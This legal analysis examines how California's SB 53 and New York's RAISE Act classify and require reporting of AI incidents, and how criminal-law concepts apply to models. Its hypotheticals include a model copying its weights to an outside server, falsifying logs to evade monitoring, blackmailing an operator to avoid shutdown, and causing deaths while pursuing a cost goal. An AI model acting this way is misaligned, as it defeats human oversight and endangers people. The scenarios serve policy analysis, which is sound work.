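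The exclusion applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Deception is therefore still potentially reportable if it happens while employees are using the model for ordinary work, during training, or in an evaluation of something else. For example, the exclusion does not apply if a model falsifies its activity log during a test of its chemistry or hacking ability. The public broadcaster KQED said the models in OpenAI's test "were told to hack" but not "to leave the building". Arnold and Llerena conclude that the test was arguably not designed to elicit deception.

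Whether an event must be reported is less clear when a model goes further than the test's designers planned. Suppose engineers set up a dummy monitoring program to see whether a model will disable it and lie. The model does so, then uses a forged password to disable the company's real monitoring. The model probably left "the context" of the evaluation when it reached systems that were not part of it, although the developer could say that it designed the test to elicit exactly this behaviour.

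Developers design their own tests, so a company could be tempted to describe every evaluation as partly a test of deception. The word "designed" limits this because it refers to what the engineers built the test to do. A plan written beforehand would be better evidence of that purpose than a label added after the model had misbehaved.

The exclusion applies only to the deception provision, not to the other three kinds of incident, although the San Francisco news site Mission Local described SB 53's reporting requirements as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. If a model being tested loses control of a robotic arm and injures a technician, the developer must report it.

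### A model that copies itself to another server

Imagine a large developer's engineers are using an unreleased frontier model to tidy up training code. On 3 March, the model copies its own weights to a server it has rented from a cloud company. The engineers never authorised the copying, but the model does it openly, recording every command in the usual log and mentioning the copy in its daily summary. The engineers delete the copy that afternoon, before it has done anything.

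The developer does not have to report this, even if the copying counts as evading its control. The exfiltration injured nobody, no harm resulted, and the model did not deceive anyone. Changing one fact at a time gives these results:

| Change to the case | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| The copy disrupts a hospital's network and injures one patient | Yes, as exfiltration resulting in bodily injury and probably also as a loss-of-control incident |
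| The copy destroys $3 million of the cloud company's data | Only if the risk was catastrophic and harm below the threshold is enough |
| The copy destroys $1.2 billion of property in a single incident | Yes, if the event meets the rest of the definition of catastrophic risk |
| The model deletes log entries to hide the copying from its developer | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
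| It deletes them in a test of whether it will hide such copying | No, because of the evaluation exclusion |
| It deletes them in a test of its hacking ability | Yes, on the same condition as outside a test |
| It hides the copying from the cloud company by using a false name, but tells its developer | No, because the developer is not the target |
| A thief copies the weights instead, and nobody gets hurt | No |

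Until someone suffers harm, then, a developer's duty to report depends on whether the model hid what it was doing from the developer. As a result, a minor event can be reportable when a more serious one is not. If a model announces that it is leaving and copies itself to 50 servers faster than engineers can delete the copies, the developer has nothing to report. But the developer may have to report a deception incident if a model clumsily edits one log entry, even though engineers could have stopped it with a single command.

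### When the clock starts

A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering the critical safety incident", according to AGORA's copy of the act. Discovery could mean learning what happened or realising that it qualifies as an incident. A developer in New York has 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, according to the New York State Assembly's print of the amendment.

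Suppose that on 10 June engineers learn that a model falsified its logs to keep a forbidden process running, and on 20 June the company's safety committee decides that this was a deception incident. In California, the report is due by 25 June if the engineers' discovery starts the clock, or by 5 July if the committee's decision does. In New York, it is due by 13 June if the facts known on 10 June already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and by 23 June if they did not. The reasonable-belief test would almost never matter if, as a developer might argue, the word "or" in New York's law let developers choose the later date.

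New York's test makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by putting off the conclusion that an incident occurred. But it doesn't force the developer to look for incidents, because the reporting period starts only once the developer learns the facts. Neither law specifies whose knowledge counts, so a developer could dispute whether it had learned something that only a junior engineer knew. If a model deceives its developer in January and the developer finds out in June, the report is not five months late, because neither state's reporting period began in January.

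The initial report can be brief, and the developer may amend it later. Both states' reporting systems must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a cloud company that finds a model's weights on its servers could file its own report. The state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

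The 24-hour rule covers only emergencies that arise from "a critical safety incident", so the event must already be one of the four kinds. Suppose the copied model begins attacking a hospital's network, and its developer can see the attack but cannot stop it. Until the attack injures someone, there may be no critical safety incident and hence no duty under the 24-hour rule. Any sensible company would call the hospital and the police anyway, and other laws may require it to. The rule applies more clearly when a model has already injured one person and threatens others, or when it has been deceiving its developer.

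### Oversight during internal use

A large developer's framework must cover some of what the incident list omits, because it must address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. A model can circumvent oversight without deceiving or injuring anyone, so a developer has to plan for open copying like that of 3 March, even though it need not report such copying as an incident. New York's wording is a little more demanding. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" this risk, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it.

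SB 53 mentions circumvention of oversight only in the provision that requires companies to plan for it in their frameworks. Singer and Phillips-Robins suggest that the periodic summaries a company sends to Cal OES must also include cases where a model circumvents oversight, but the summaries need cover only assessments the company has made. If the developer reassessed that risk after the copying in March, the state might read about it in a summary in June. If it made no assessment, it would have nothing to summarise, though it could be breaking its own framework if that promised an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that such reporting duties can encourage companies to assess less, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessments.

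The states also differ in who may see the summaries. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies, as it may with incident reports. California's act expressly lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but that permission does not include internal-use summaries. The act also tells Cal OES to limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because often only a company's own employees can use its most capable models, and the federal government may need to know what those models have done.

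## How the wording changed between 2024 and 2026

The autonomous-crime clause began in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York legislators adapted it for the original RAISE Act, California legislators rewrote it for SB 53, and New York then replaced its version with California's. These changes narrowed the clause to fewer crimes and to cases with less human involvement. The evasion clause was in SB 53 by March 2025 and has barely changed since. Legislators narrowed the duty to report incidents more than they narrowed either clause. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required developers to report some escapes that hurt nobody, but the current laws seldom require this.

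| Version | Harm required | Human role | Crimes covered | Evading control | Harm needed to report lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Mass casualties or $500 million | Model acts "autonomously" | Serious or violent felonies | Not listed | None |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Mass casualties or $500 million | "Limited" oversight, intervention or supervision | Any requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Not listed | None |
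| SB 53, March 2025 | More than 100 people or over $1 billion | "Limited" intervention | Any requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Listed | No reporting duty |
| RAISE as introduced, March 2025 | 100 or more people or at least $1 billion | "Limited" intervention | Any requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Not mentioned | None |
| Original RAISE as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more people or at least $1 billion | "No meaningful" intervention | Any requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | In the testing rules only | None |
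| SB 53, early July 2025 | More than 100 people or over $1 billion | "Limited" intervention | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Listed | Death, injury or property damage |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025, and amended RAISE, March 2026 | More than 50 people or over $1 billion | "No meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Listed | Death or bodily injury |

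### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", including some harm from a model committing crimes. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows how the committee changed this clause. The earlier text covered a model that "autonomously" broke any provision of the Penal Code and thereby hurt someone or took or damaged property. The committee limited the clause to serious or violent felonies. In both versions, the test was what crime a human would have committed by acting "with the requisite mental state" (or similar wording), so a court would have assumed the mental element.

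Legislators changed the clause again before passing the bill in August. The final text, which LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) reproduces, covered a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The model's conduct had to cause death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. The same conduct by a human also had to be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding such a crime.

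The August wording was much broader than the June text. If an employee reads one in 20 of a model's commands, it is hard to say whether the present laws' definitions apply, but that oversight is clearly "limited". The list of crimes also grew from the gravest felonies to almost every offence except those that require little or no fault. But legislators removed the assumption about the mental element and used that element only to select which crimes counted. Wiener had promised the committee that he would keep adjusting the language for clarity and to match industry terms, but the analysis predates the August wording and doesn't explain it.

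The committee also narrowed the bill's exemption for harms that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. It wrote that this exemption might have covered a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The narrower exemption applied only to publicly accessible information, and both states' laws still contain a version of it.

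SB 1047 had no evasion clause. If a model caused a disaster by escaping control, without doing anything criminal, the disaster could have counted as a critical harm only under a final category for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill dealt with escape mainly by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down and to report certain incidents even if nobody was hurt. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

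The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the shutdown duty and to the possibility that developers could be held liable for what other people did with a model. It argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm". The committee partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled.

In vetoing the bill, Newsom objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His reasons had little to do with the autonomous-crime clause. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie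 Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to study how to regulate frontier models.

### Original RAISE

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* described it as inspired by SB 1047. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, Bores said that AI companies had made safety commitments and then behaved in ways that "didn't add up to those commitments". He said the bill required less of them than they had promised but set some baselines.

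#### From "limited" to "no meaningful"

New York publishes each version of a bill as a separate print. In the first print, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the clause covered a model that acted with "limited human intervention". Bores kept SB 1047's list of crimes but left out the words "oversight" and "supervision". The New York State Senate kept "limited" in its A print. The B prints, which the Assembly and the Senate passed in June, changed the wording to "no meaningful human intervention".

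Suppose a fraudster chooses a bank each morning and lets a model steal from it all day. The first print would have covered the thefts because the fraudster's intervention is limited, but the B prints probably would not because that intervention is also meaningful.

Some summaries misstated the bill. The law firm Morgan Lewis published *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* in July 2025, after the legislature had passed the bill, but it still used the old phrase "limited human intervention". It also included harm from a developer's "creation" of a model, a word that legislators had deleted. IAPP had the right phrase but presented a lack of human intervention as enough by itself, when the conduct also had to be a crime.

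The B prints also narrowed developers' responsibility for harm that other people inflicted. Under the first print, a developer was responsible if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the B prints, its activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the harm had to be one that better design, security or safety procedures could have prevented or reduced. Legislators also removed mandatory outside audits and the protections for whistleblowers.

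Evasion first appeared in the bill in the Senate's A print, which required a developer to describe how it tested whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. SB 53 already contained nearly the same phrase, so New York's drafters may have taken it from there. They did not add evasion to the definition of critical harm, so if a model running a chemical plant ignored a command to shut down and the resulting leak killed 150 people, this would have been critical harm only if a person who did the same would have committed a crime.

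#### Incidents without injuries

Under original RAISE, a large developer had to report a "safety incident" to the state within 72 hours. Any known case of critical harm was a safety incident. So were these events, if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
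- the critical failure of any technical or administrative control;
- unauthorised use of a model.

None of these events had to injure anyone or damage anything. The model in the earlier example openly copied its weights to a rented server on 3 March. The engineers had not asked for the copying, and the weights had escaped, so the developer would have had to report the event if it provided evidence of increased risk, which it does not have to do today. Without the condition about risk, the first item would have been extremely broad, because it would also have covered a coding model that installed a program nobody asked for.

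New York's legislators took this list almost word for word from SB 1047 but changed the condition. SB 1047 required an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. Suppose a model breaks out of one sealed test network into another, and engineers delete the copy within a minute. Because the copy is gone, the incident may not have increased the risk. But it showed the engineers that the model is more dangerous than they thought, and original RAISE required them to report that kind of evidence. Original RAISE also had no evaluation exclusion, so the developer would not have been excused just because the incident happened in a test.

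#### The deployment ban

Original RAISE prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying the model. "Deploy" included using the model, except to train, develop or evaluate it or to comply with the law. Letting staff use an unreleased model for ordinary office work therefore counted as deploying it, so the ban applied. The narrower definition of "deploy" in today's laws would leave that use out.

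The legislature did not define "unreasonable". Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this left officials to decide which risks justified action, with little democratic control. The term was vague, but the bill as passed gave no agency the power to write rules on the subject. The Attorney General could have sued a developer, leaving a judge to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. A developer would still have had to make that judgement before releasing a model, without knowing whether a court would agree.

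### SB 53, from whistleblowers to catastrophic risk

California's legislature amended SB 53 seven times between February and September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) reproduces a modest early version that proposed a public computing cluster and protected employees who warned of a "critical risk". The definition of that term already included "a foundation model evading the control of its developer or user". It also covered a model committing any of a long list of crimes, taken from SB 1047, with "limited human intervention".

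This broad definition met little resistance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53 (2025) listed evasion of developers' and deployers' control among the significant risks of large models, and recorded no timely opposition to the bill. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. At that stage the definition determined what employees could disclose without retaliation, and companies did not have to assess or report anything under it.

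#### The July rewrite

The governor's experts published their final report in June. A press release from Wiener's office quoted their finding that evidence for "loss of control concerns" had grown since their March draft. On 8 July, Wiener turned SB 53 into a bill about safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports, much as MultiState had expected in the spring.

One phrase in both laws, "circumventing oversight mechanisms", seems to come from the report, where the experts used it as an example of the deceptive behaviour that capable systems may develop. The phrase was already in the July bill's rules on internal use. But the evasion clause cannot come from the final report, because it was in the bill three months earlier.

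According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July text replaced "critical risk" with "catastrophic risk", which had to involve one of four "dangerous capabilities". Three of these were the capacity to commit extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention, the capacity to evade control, and the capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The cyberattack capability had no condition about human involvement. The committee justified these categories by arguing that models could now do things that once required an expert. It also argued that because models could operate "with minimal or no human prompting", they might commit crimes or evade control in ways that earlier technologies could not.

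Developers' duties in the bill also referred to evasion more directly than they do now. A developer would have had to describe how it tested for the risk of models evading control and publish its assessments of risk from internal use. The committee also proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control. The signed law contains none of these duties in that form.

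#### The September cuts

Legislators amended the bill again on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. These amendments replaced "serious or violent felony" with murder and assault, leaving a short, closed list of crimes. They also moved cyberattacks into the autonomous-crime clause, so helping a person carry one out no longer counted. "Limited human intervention" became "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which combines "meaningful" from the original RAISE Act with the three nouns from SB 1047.

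The table shows the effect in particular cases, assuming that each case meets the other conditions.

| Case | SB 53 on 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised model burns $2 billion of warehouse goods and hurts nobody | Catastrophic, since arson is a serious felony in California | Outside the autonomous-crime clause |
| A gang approves every command as a model attacks a power grid, destroying $2 billion of equipment | Catastrophic | Probably not catastrophic |
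| A model steals $1.2 billion in 12,000 thefts over ten months | Catastrophic, as one "scheme, or course of conduct" | Probably not, because the harm must come from a single incident |
| A model evades control and kills 80 people | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| A model openly copies its weights without permission and hurts nobody | Reportable | Not reportable |
| A model locks out its operators and destroys $900 million of equipment | Reportable as loss of control | Not a loss-of-control incident |
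| A model falsifies a log to defeat its developer's monitoring during ordinary work | Reportable | Reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

In the fourth case, legislators instead broadened the bill by lowering the threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50. The committee's September analysis did not explain that change, but it listed more than a dozen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Two of these bear directly on control. Legislators had folded "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, and they had limited some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

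The evasion clause barely changed. The July text referred to a model's capacity to "evade" control, and the final text refers to a model actually "evading" it during an incident. Neither version required the evasion to show increased risk. In the enacted text, the words "materially increased catastrophic risk" apply to the deception incident, and summaries that attach them to the evasion clause are wrong.

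It is harder to establish who asked for which change. At a hearing on 11 September, Wiener said the latest amendments followed intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration", according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said they came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Neither named a particular company or official as the source of the changes to the control clauses. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet still opposed the bill unless it was amended further, while Anthropic supported it.

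The clauses received little attention that day. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked for the worst scenario the bill was meant to prevent, Wiener mentioned weapons of mass destruction, attacks on the banking system or the electric grid, and large cybercrimes. He did not mention a model escaping its developer's control, although that had been in the bill since at least March. The Assembly passed SB 53 the next day by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed to the amendments on 13 September by 29 to 8.

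### New York adopts California's definitions

Governor Hochul signed original RAISE on 19 December 2025. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the act's sponsors, still described the act as addressing severe risks such as "automated criminal activity". Eighteen days later, Bores introduced a bill to repeal the whole article and replace it with a new one.

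New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing with its sponsors on changes to pass in the new year, and the timing suggests this happened here. The findings in the New York State Assembly's print of the replacement give only general reasons. They call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" because not all developers were publishing consistent and sufficient information. That is a reason to require disclosure, but it does not explain why the legislature dropped the deployment ban or stopped covering incidents without injuries.

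The original RAISE Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed its replacement, so it may technically have been in force briefly.

Besides removing the ban, the amendments to New York's act dropped reckless and grossly negligent crimes from its list and removed some smaller models, trained by developers on the output of larger ones, from its definition of a frontier model. The new wording about human involvement is also narrower. If a bank employee watched a model drain customers' accounts, understood what was happening and did nothing, the original act would have applied because there was no meaningful intervention. Under the amended act, the bank could argue that the employee's watching was meaningful oversight, which would take the thefts outside the autonomous-crime clause.

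In other respects the replacement is stricter. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 51, and evading control became one of the ways a catastrophe can come about, whether or not the model commits a crime. The replacement also adds a duty to send summaries of internal-use assessments to the state. Legislators kept New York's shorter reporting deadline and extended the duty to report incidents, which had applied only to large developers, to every frontier developer.

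## Applying criminal law to a model

A model cannot commit a crime under present law, because criminal law imposes duties only on people and organisations. The legislatures therefore wrote the autonomous-crime clause to cover, besides cyberattacks, anything that "would constitute the crime of" murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. This test is difficult to apply because a crime usually combines an act with a mental element, such as an intention to kill, and people disagree about whether a model can intend anything.

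### The imaginary human

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this device the "Fictive Approach". It appeals mainly because a legislature can use it without making AI systems legal persons or creating a new category for them. It also fits everyday speech, since someone who complains that a chatbot infringed copyright probably means that a person who did the same would have infringed it. Lawyers reason similarly when they call a king's acts unlawful even though he is immune from prosecution.

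O'Keefe used the same device in an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, but now prefers to give AI agents actual legal duties, mainly because the comparison with humans may stop working. Agents may soon delegate work to copies of themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once and erase their own memories. A judge would then have to decide whether an act no human could perform would be a crime if a human did it.

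The high thresholds in the two laws make such cases more likely. Suppose a model steals $1.1 billion in an afternoon by talking 30,000 people into transferring their savings. No human could hold 30,000 conversations at once, but a court could compare each one with an ordinary fraud and add up the losses. A human equivalent is harder to find when one copy of a model learns that a gas is poisonous and another copy, which never received that information, releases it. The court would have to decide whether the imaginary human knows what both copies know.

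O'Keefe's other objections to the Fictive Approach matter less here. The approach cannot handle offences that only an AI could commit, but the four listed crimes are centuries old. It also does not by itself make an employer or operator liable for an AI's wrongs, but the clause makes nobody liable for the listed crimes.

The legislatures also left open what sort of human to imagine. They wrote "a human" without specifying age or mental capacity. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Rhode Island bill that specified "an adult human of sound mind", and a court in California or New York would surely assume the same. It is less clear how able this adult should be. When California juries judge self-defence, they do not adjust the reasonable-person standard for a defendant's mental illness, but they do consider physical limitations, according to the model jury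 instructions in California Courts' *CALCRIM 2025 Supplement* (2025). By analogy, a court could give the imaginary human the model's information, tools and permissions but only ordinary understanding. One of O'Keefe and colleagues' own proposals would add the model's cognitive abilities, which would leave a model less excuse for missing a danger it could have quickly worked out.

### Three ways to treat the mental element

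The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required courts to assume that the imaginary human acted with the necessary state of mind. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains such an instruction, so at least three readings are possible.

On the act-only reading, a court looks at what the model did and ignores the mental element. In its favour, "conduct" often means outward behaviour, and a disaster is just as bad if nobody intended it. The definition also requires a foreseeable risk, which would exclude freak accidents. But some crimes hardly exist without the mental element. A traveller who takes someone else's suitcase and means to keep it has stolen it, unless she thinks it is hers. Murder would also lose its meaning, because often only a state of mind separates it from manslaughter or an accident. The legislators could have written "homicide" if they had wanted every killing to count.

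Under the inference reading, the court asks what state of mind a jury would infer if a person had done the same things with the same information. Juries already infer a defendant's state of mind this way because they cannot observe it directly. This reading distinguishes murder from accident without requiring anyone to decide whether models have minds. Its weakness is that the same behaviour may indicate different things in a person and a model. A person who types a threat almost always wants something, but a model might produce one because the conversation resembles a thriller in its training data.

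The actual-mind reading requires the model to have actually had the intention or knowledge that the crime requires. This reading follows the word "crime" most closely, but it makes the imaginary human mostly unnecessary, because the court would be examining the model's own mind. If models have no mental states, the clause would cover only cyberattacks.

The inference reading is probably the best of these because it gives some effect to both the names of the crimes and the comparison with a human.

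### Whether a model can intend anything

Scholars have mostly discussed the mental element of crimes to decide whom to punish. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing fault in AI systems, argues that when an AI acts, there is no culpable mind to which criminal intent can attach. Courts convict corporations, which also have no minds, by attributing a human agent's intent to the company. When there is no such human, prosecutors may charge the person closest to the harm. After a fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver.

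O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many of the mental states in criminal law are functional. An intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring about a result and avoid whatever would prevent it, and developers arguably try to train such dispositions into their models. A model could have an intention in this sense without feelings or experiences. They also doubt that courts need to resolve the metaphysical questions. Courts attribute mental states to corporations despite philosophical objections because doing so helps distinguish blameworthy companies from blameless ones.

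The same article suggests that a court could presume a model knew whatever information someone had put into it, and could examine the model's instructions and training. The court could also read the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. That text may not reflect what produced the answer, so an innocent chain of thought proves little. Research on the computations inside models might eventually show whether a model foresaw a result. A court would weigh all this evidence together, as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed for corporations. Such evidence would suit the inference reading well.

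O'Keefe and colleagues also propose a fallback close to the act-only reading. An AI would commit an offence if it performed the forbidden act when a reasonable person with its information and abilities would have expected the harm. They would add an asterisk to the offence's name to distinguish it from the human version, as in "deceptive business practice*". Under the autonomous-crime clause, this test would treat many careless killings as murder.

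*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) is more doubtful that courts would ever accept that an AI has intent, and considers attributing the designer's indirect intent to the system. People indirectly intend a result when they do not want it but know that their actions are almost certain to cause it. This approach fits the autonomous-crime clause poorly because a developer seldom knows that its model is almost certain to kill.

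The answer may also depend on how a system learns. Some agents learn by trial and error without building a model of their surroundings. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that their behaviour is closer to people's fast, habitual thinking, which can still be intentional, than to sleepwalking, where a lack of awareness can be a defence.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes possible reforms, including a wider definition of intent, legal personhood for AI agents, and a rule that treats AI agents as equivalent to human actors. California and New York have in effect adopted the last of these, but only to classify risks.

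O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and require developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The agents would become "legal actors", with duties but no rights. In a critique of this proposal, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) compares these legal actors with Spain's entities without legal personality. O'Keefe and colleagues also answer the common objection that an AI is a tool, and that nobody blames the knife for a stabbing. They argue that if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so. They reply to a second objection, that an agent without intentions cannot break laws that require them, by arguing that the agent can at least avoid the forbidden act. An agent that never makes false statements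 to obtain property complies with the law against doing so, whatever its state of mind.

### The comparison with juvenile law

New York's family courts have long applied a similar test to children, asking whether a child did something that would be a crime for an adult. In *In re Winship*, a New York case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1970, the authorities accused a 12-year-old boy of taking $112 from a woman's pocketbook, which would have been larceny for an adult.

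When juvenile courts consider whether a child's act would be a crime for an adult, they change only the child's age and keep the mental element. A boy who picked up the wrong pocketbook by mistake would not have done anything that is larceny for an adult. For children under 14, California also requires clear proof that they knew the act was wrong before treating them as capable of crime. Youth can matter even after 18. According to California Courts' summary of *People v. Pittman* (2023), an appeal court told a trial judge to consider whether a 21-year-old's youth had affected his ability to form the mental state for murder.

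All this counts against the act-only reading, but the analogy with a child fails on intent, where it would be most useful. Everyone accepts that a 12-year-old has intentions, so a court can look for them and then ask what they would amount to in an adult. Applying the same comparison to a model may lead a court to attribute intentions to it that it never had.

The stakes are also higher in juvenile court. A child may lose his liberty, which is why the Supreme Court in *Winship* required proof beyond reasonable doubt. A developer's decision to classify a risk as catastrophic doesn't send anyone to jail, so looser inferences are easier to defend. The developer also has to predict what a model might do and what state of mind that behaviour would suggest, whereas a juvenile court judges an act that has already happened.

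### A threat to avoid being switched off

Suppose a model controls the floodgates of a dam. On a night of heavy rain, the operator decides to switch it off because its readings look wrong. The model has access to his email and writes to him that unless he leaves it running, it will tell his employer about a drink-driving conviction he has concealed. He gives in, and three hours later the model opens the gates at the wrong moment, causing a flood that kills 70 people. Models have made similar threats in experiments.

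The mental element is fairly easy to establish here because the purpose is clear from the message. If a human colleague had sent it, a jury would infer an intention to frighten the operator into complying. It is harder to tell whether the model obtained the kind of thing that extortion requires.

Public.Law's *Penal Code section 518* defines extortion in California as obtaining "property or other consideration" by force or fear, and defines consideration as "anything of value". A threat to expose a secret is enough to establish fear, according to WomensLaw's *Fear used to extort; threats inducing*. Time on the dam's computers is worth money, so the state could argue that the model obtained something of value. The developer would answer that the operator handed over nothing and only left things as they were. If the operator was a public officer, his decision might also be an "official act",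 which section 518 covers separately.

According to Justia's *CALCRIM No. 1831. Extortion by Threatening Letter*, extortion by threatening letter is complete in California when the letter is mailed, so a written threat can be a crime even if it fails. That rule will rarely matter for catastrophic risk. If the operator had ignored the message and switched the model off, there would have been no flood.

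In New York, extortion requires someone to "deliver" property, according to the New York State Senate's *Larceny; defined* (2024), and it is hard to see what the operator delivered. The threat fits coercion much better. The New York State Senate's *Coercion in the third degree* covers using fear, including by threatening to expose a secret, to keep people from doing something they have a legal right to do. Coercion is not one of the four listed crimes, though, so the same threat may be extortion in California but almost certainly isn't in New York.

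The evasion clause would probably cover the dam example in both states, because the model got around the operator's power to switch it off. The clause would not apply if the model had instead threatened a private weather forecaster to make her withdraw a flood warning. She is neither the developer nor a user, so she would have had no control over the model for it to evade.

### Deaths on the way to another goal

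Suppose a model manages a city's electricity supply with instructions to keep costs down. During a heat wave, the price of power rises sharply, and the model cuts off electricity to 20,000 flats overnight while nobody is monitoring it. Seventy residents die. Their deaths did not help the model meet its goal, since it would have saved the same amount of money if everyone had survived.

Murder in California requires malice, which can be express (an intention to kill) or implied. Under the state's standard jury instruction, people have implied malice if they deliberately do something dangerous to life, know of the danger and consciously disregard it. The act must carry a high probability of death. If a model wrote in its working notes that a long power cut would very probably kill elderly residents, a jury could convict a human who had written the same notes and then cut the power. If the model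 wrote only about prices, the human might have been criminally negligent, but that is involuntary manslaughter at most. Failing to act can also be murder when the law imposes a duty to act, so a model that ignored an alarm could qualify if the imaginary human is assumed to have the duties of the model's job.

New York's standard for murder is harder to meet. Without intent to kill, second-degree murder generally requires recklessness and a "depraved indifference to human life", according to the New York State Senate's *Murder in the second degree* (2024). The state's highest court read that phrase narrowly in *People v Maldonado* (Rivera, 2014). Jose Maldonado stole a minivan in Brooklyn and fled from the police through heavy traffic. He ran red lights, drove on the wrong side of the road, narrowly missed one pedestrian and killed another. The court reduced his murder conviction to manslaughter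 because he had repeatedly swerved to avoid hitting people, whereas a depravedly indifferent person "does not care how the risk turns out". Judge Pigott dissented, arguing that the majority's leniency was unjustified.

If the model texted the residents directions to air-conditioned public buildings before cutting the power, that would resemble Maldonado's swerving. In New York, the deaths would then probably be manslaughter, even if the model had predicted them. California could still treat them as murder, because someone can send a warning knowing that it will not save everyone. If the model did nothing for the residents, a New York court would have to decide whether that showed indifference, as it might in a person, or only that the model's instructions had not mentioned them.

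California's rules on malice also make the act-only reading less attractive. Justia's *CALCRIM No. 526. Implied Malice Murder* explains that the state no longer imputes malice to people merely because they took part in a crime, though juries may still find implied malice in someone who knew of the danger. Treating every killing by a model as murder would apply to models a kind of automatic malice that California has abandoned for humans.

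| Reading | Threat at the dam | Deaths in the heat wave |
|---|---|---|
| Act-only | Arguably extortion in California, but only coercion in New York | Murder in both states |
| Inference | Same as act-only | Murder in California if the notes predict probable deaths; in New York, only if the model also appeared not to care |
| Actual-mind | Same, but only if the model really intended to frighten the operator | Murder only if the model really knew of the danger and disregarded it, or in New York really did not care |

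A developer cannot know in advance what the model's notes would contain, so the safest course is to treat any foreseeable lethal conduct as possible murder.

### Assault and theft in two states

California and New York define "assault" differently. In California it is an attempt to violently injure someone by a person who is presently able to do so. The victim need not be hurt, but recklessness is not enough. In New York someone must be injured, but the attacker need not have intended it. The New York State Senate's *Assault in the third degree* (2014) includes injuries caused recklessly, or through criminal negligence with a deadly weapon or dangerous instrument.

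California's coverage of failed attempts hardly matters for catastrophic risk, which requires enormous harm, but New York's coverage of recklessness matters a good deal. Suppose a model pilots a ferry at full speed through fog to keep to its timetable and hits a pier, seriously injuring 60 passengers. A captain who knowingly took that risk would have committed reckless assault in New York but probably no assault in California. The autonomous-crime clause would therefore cover the model's conduct under New York's act but probably not under California's, although the wording is identical.

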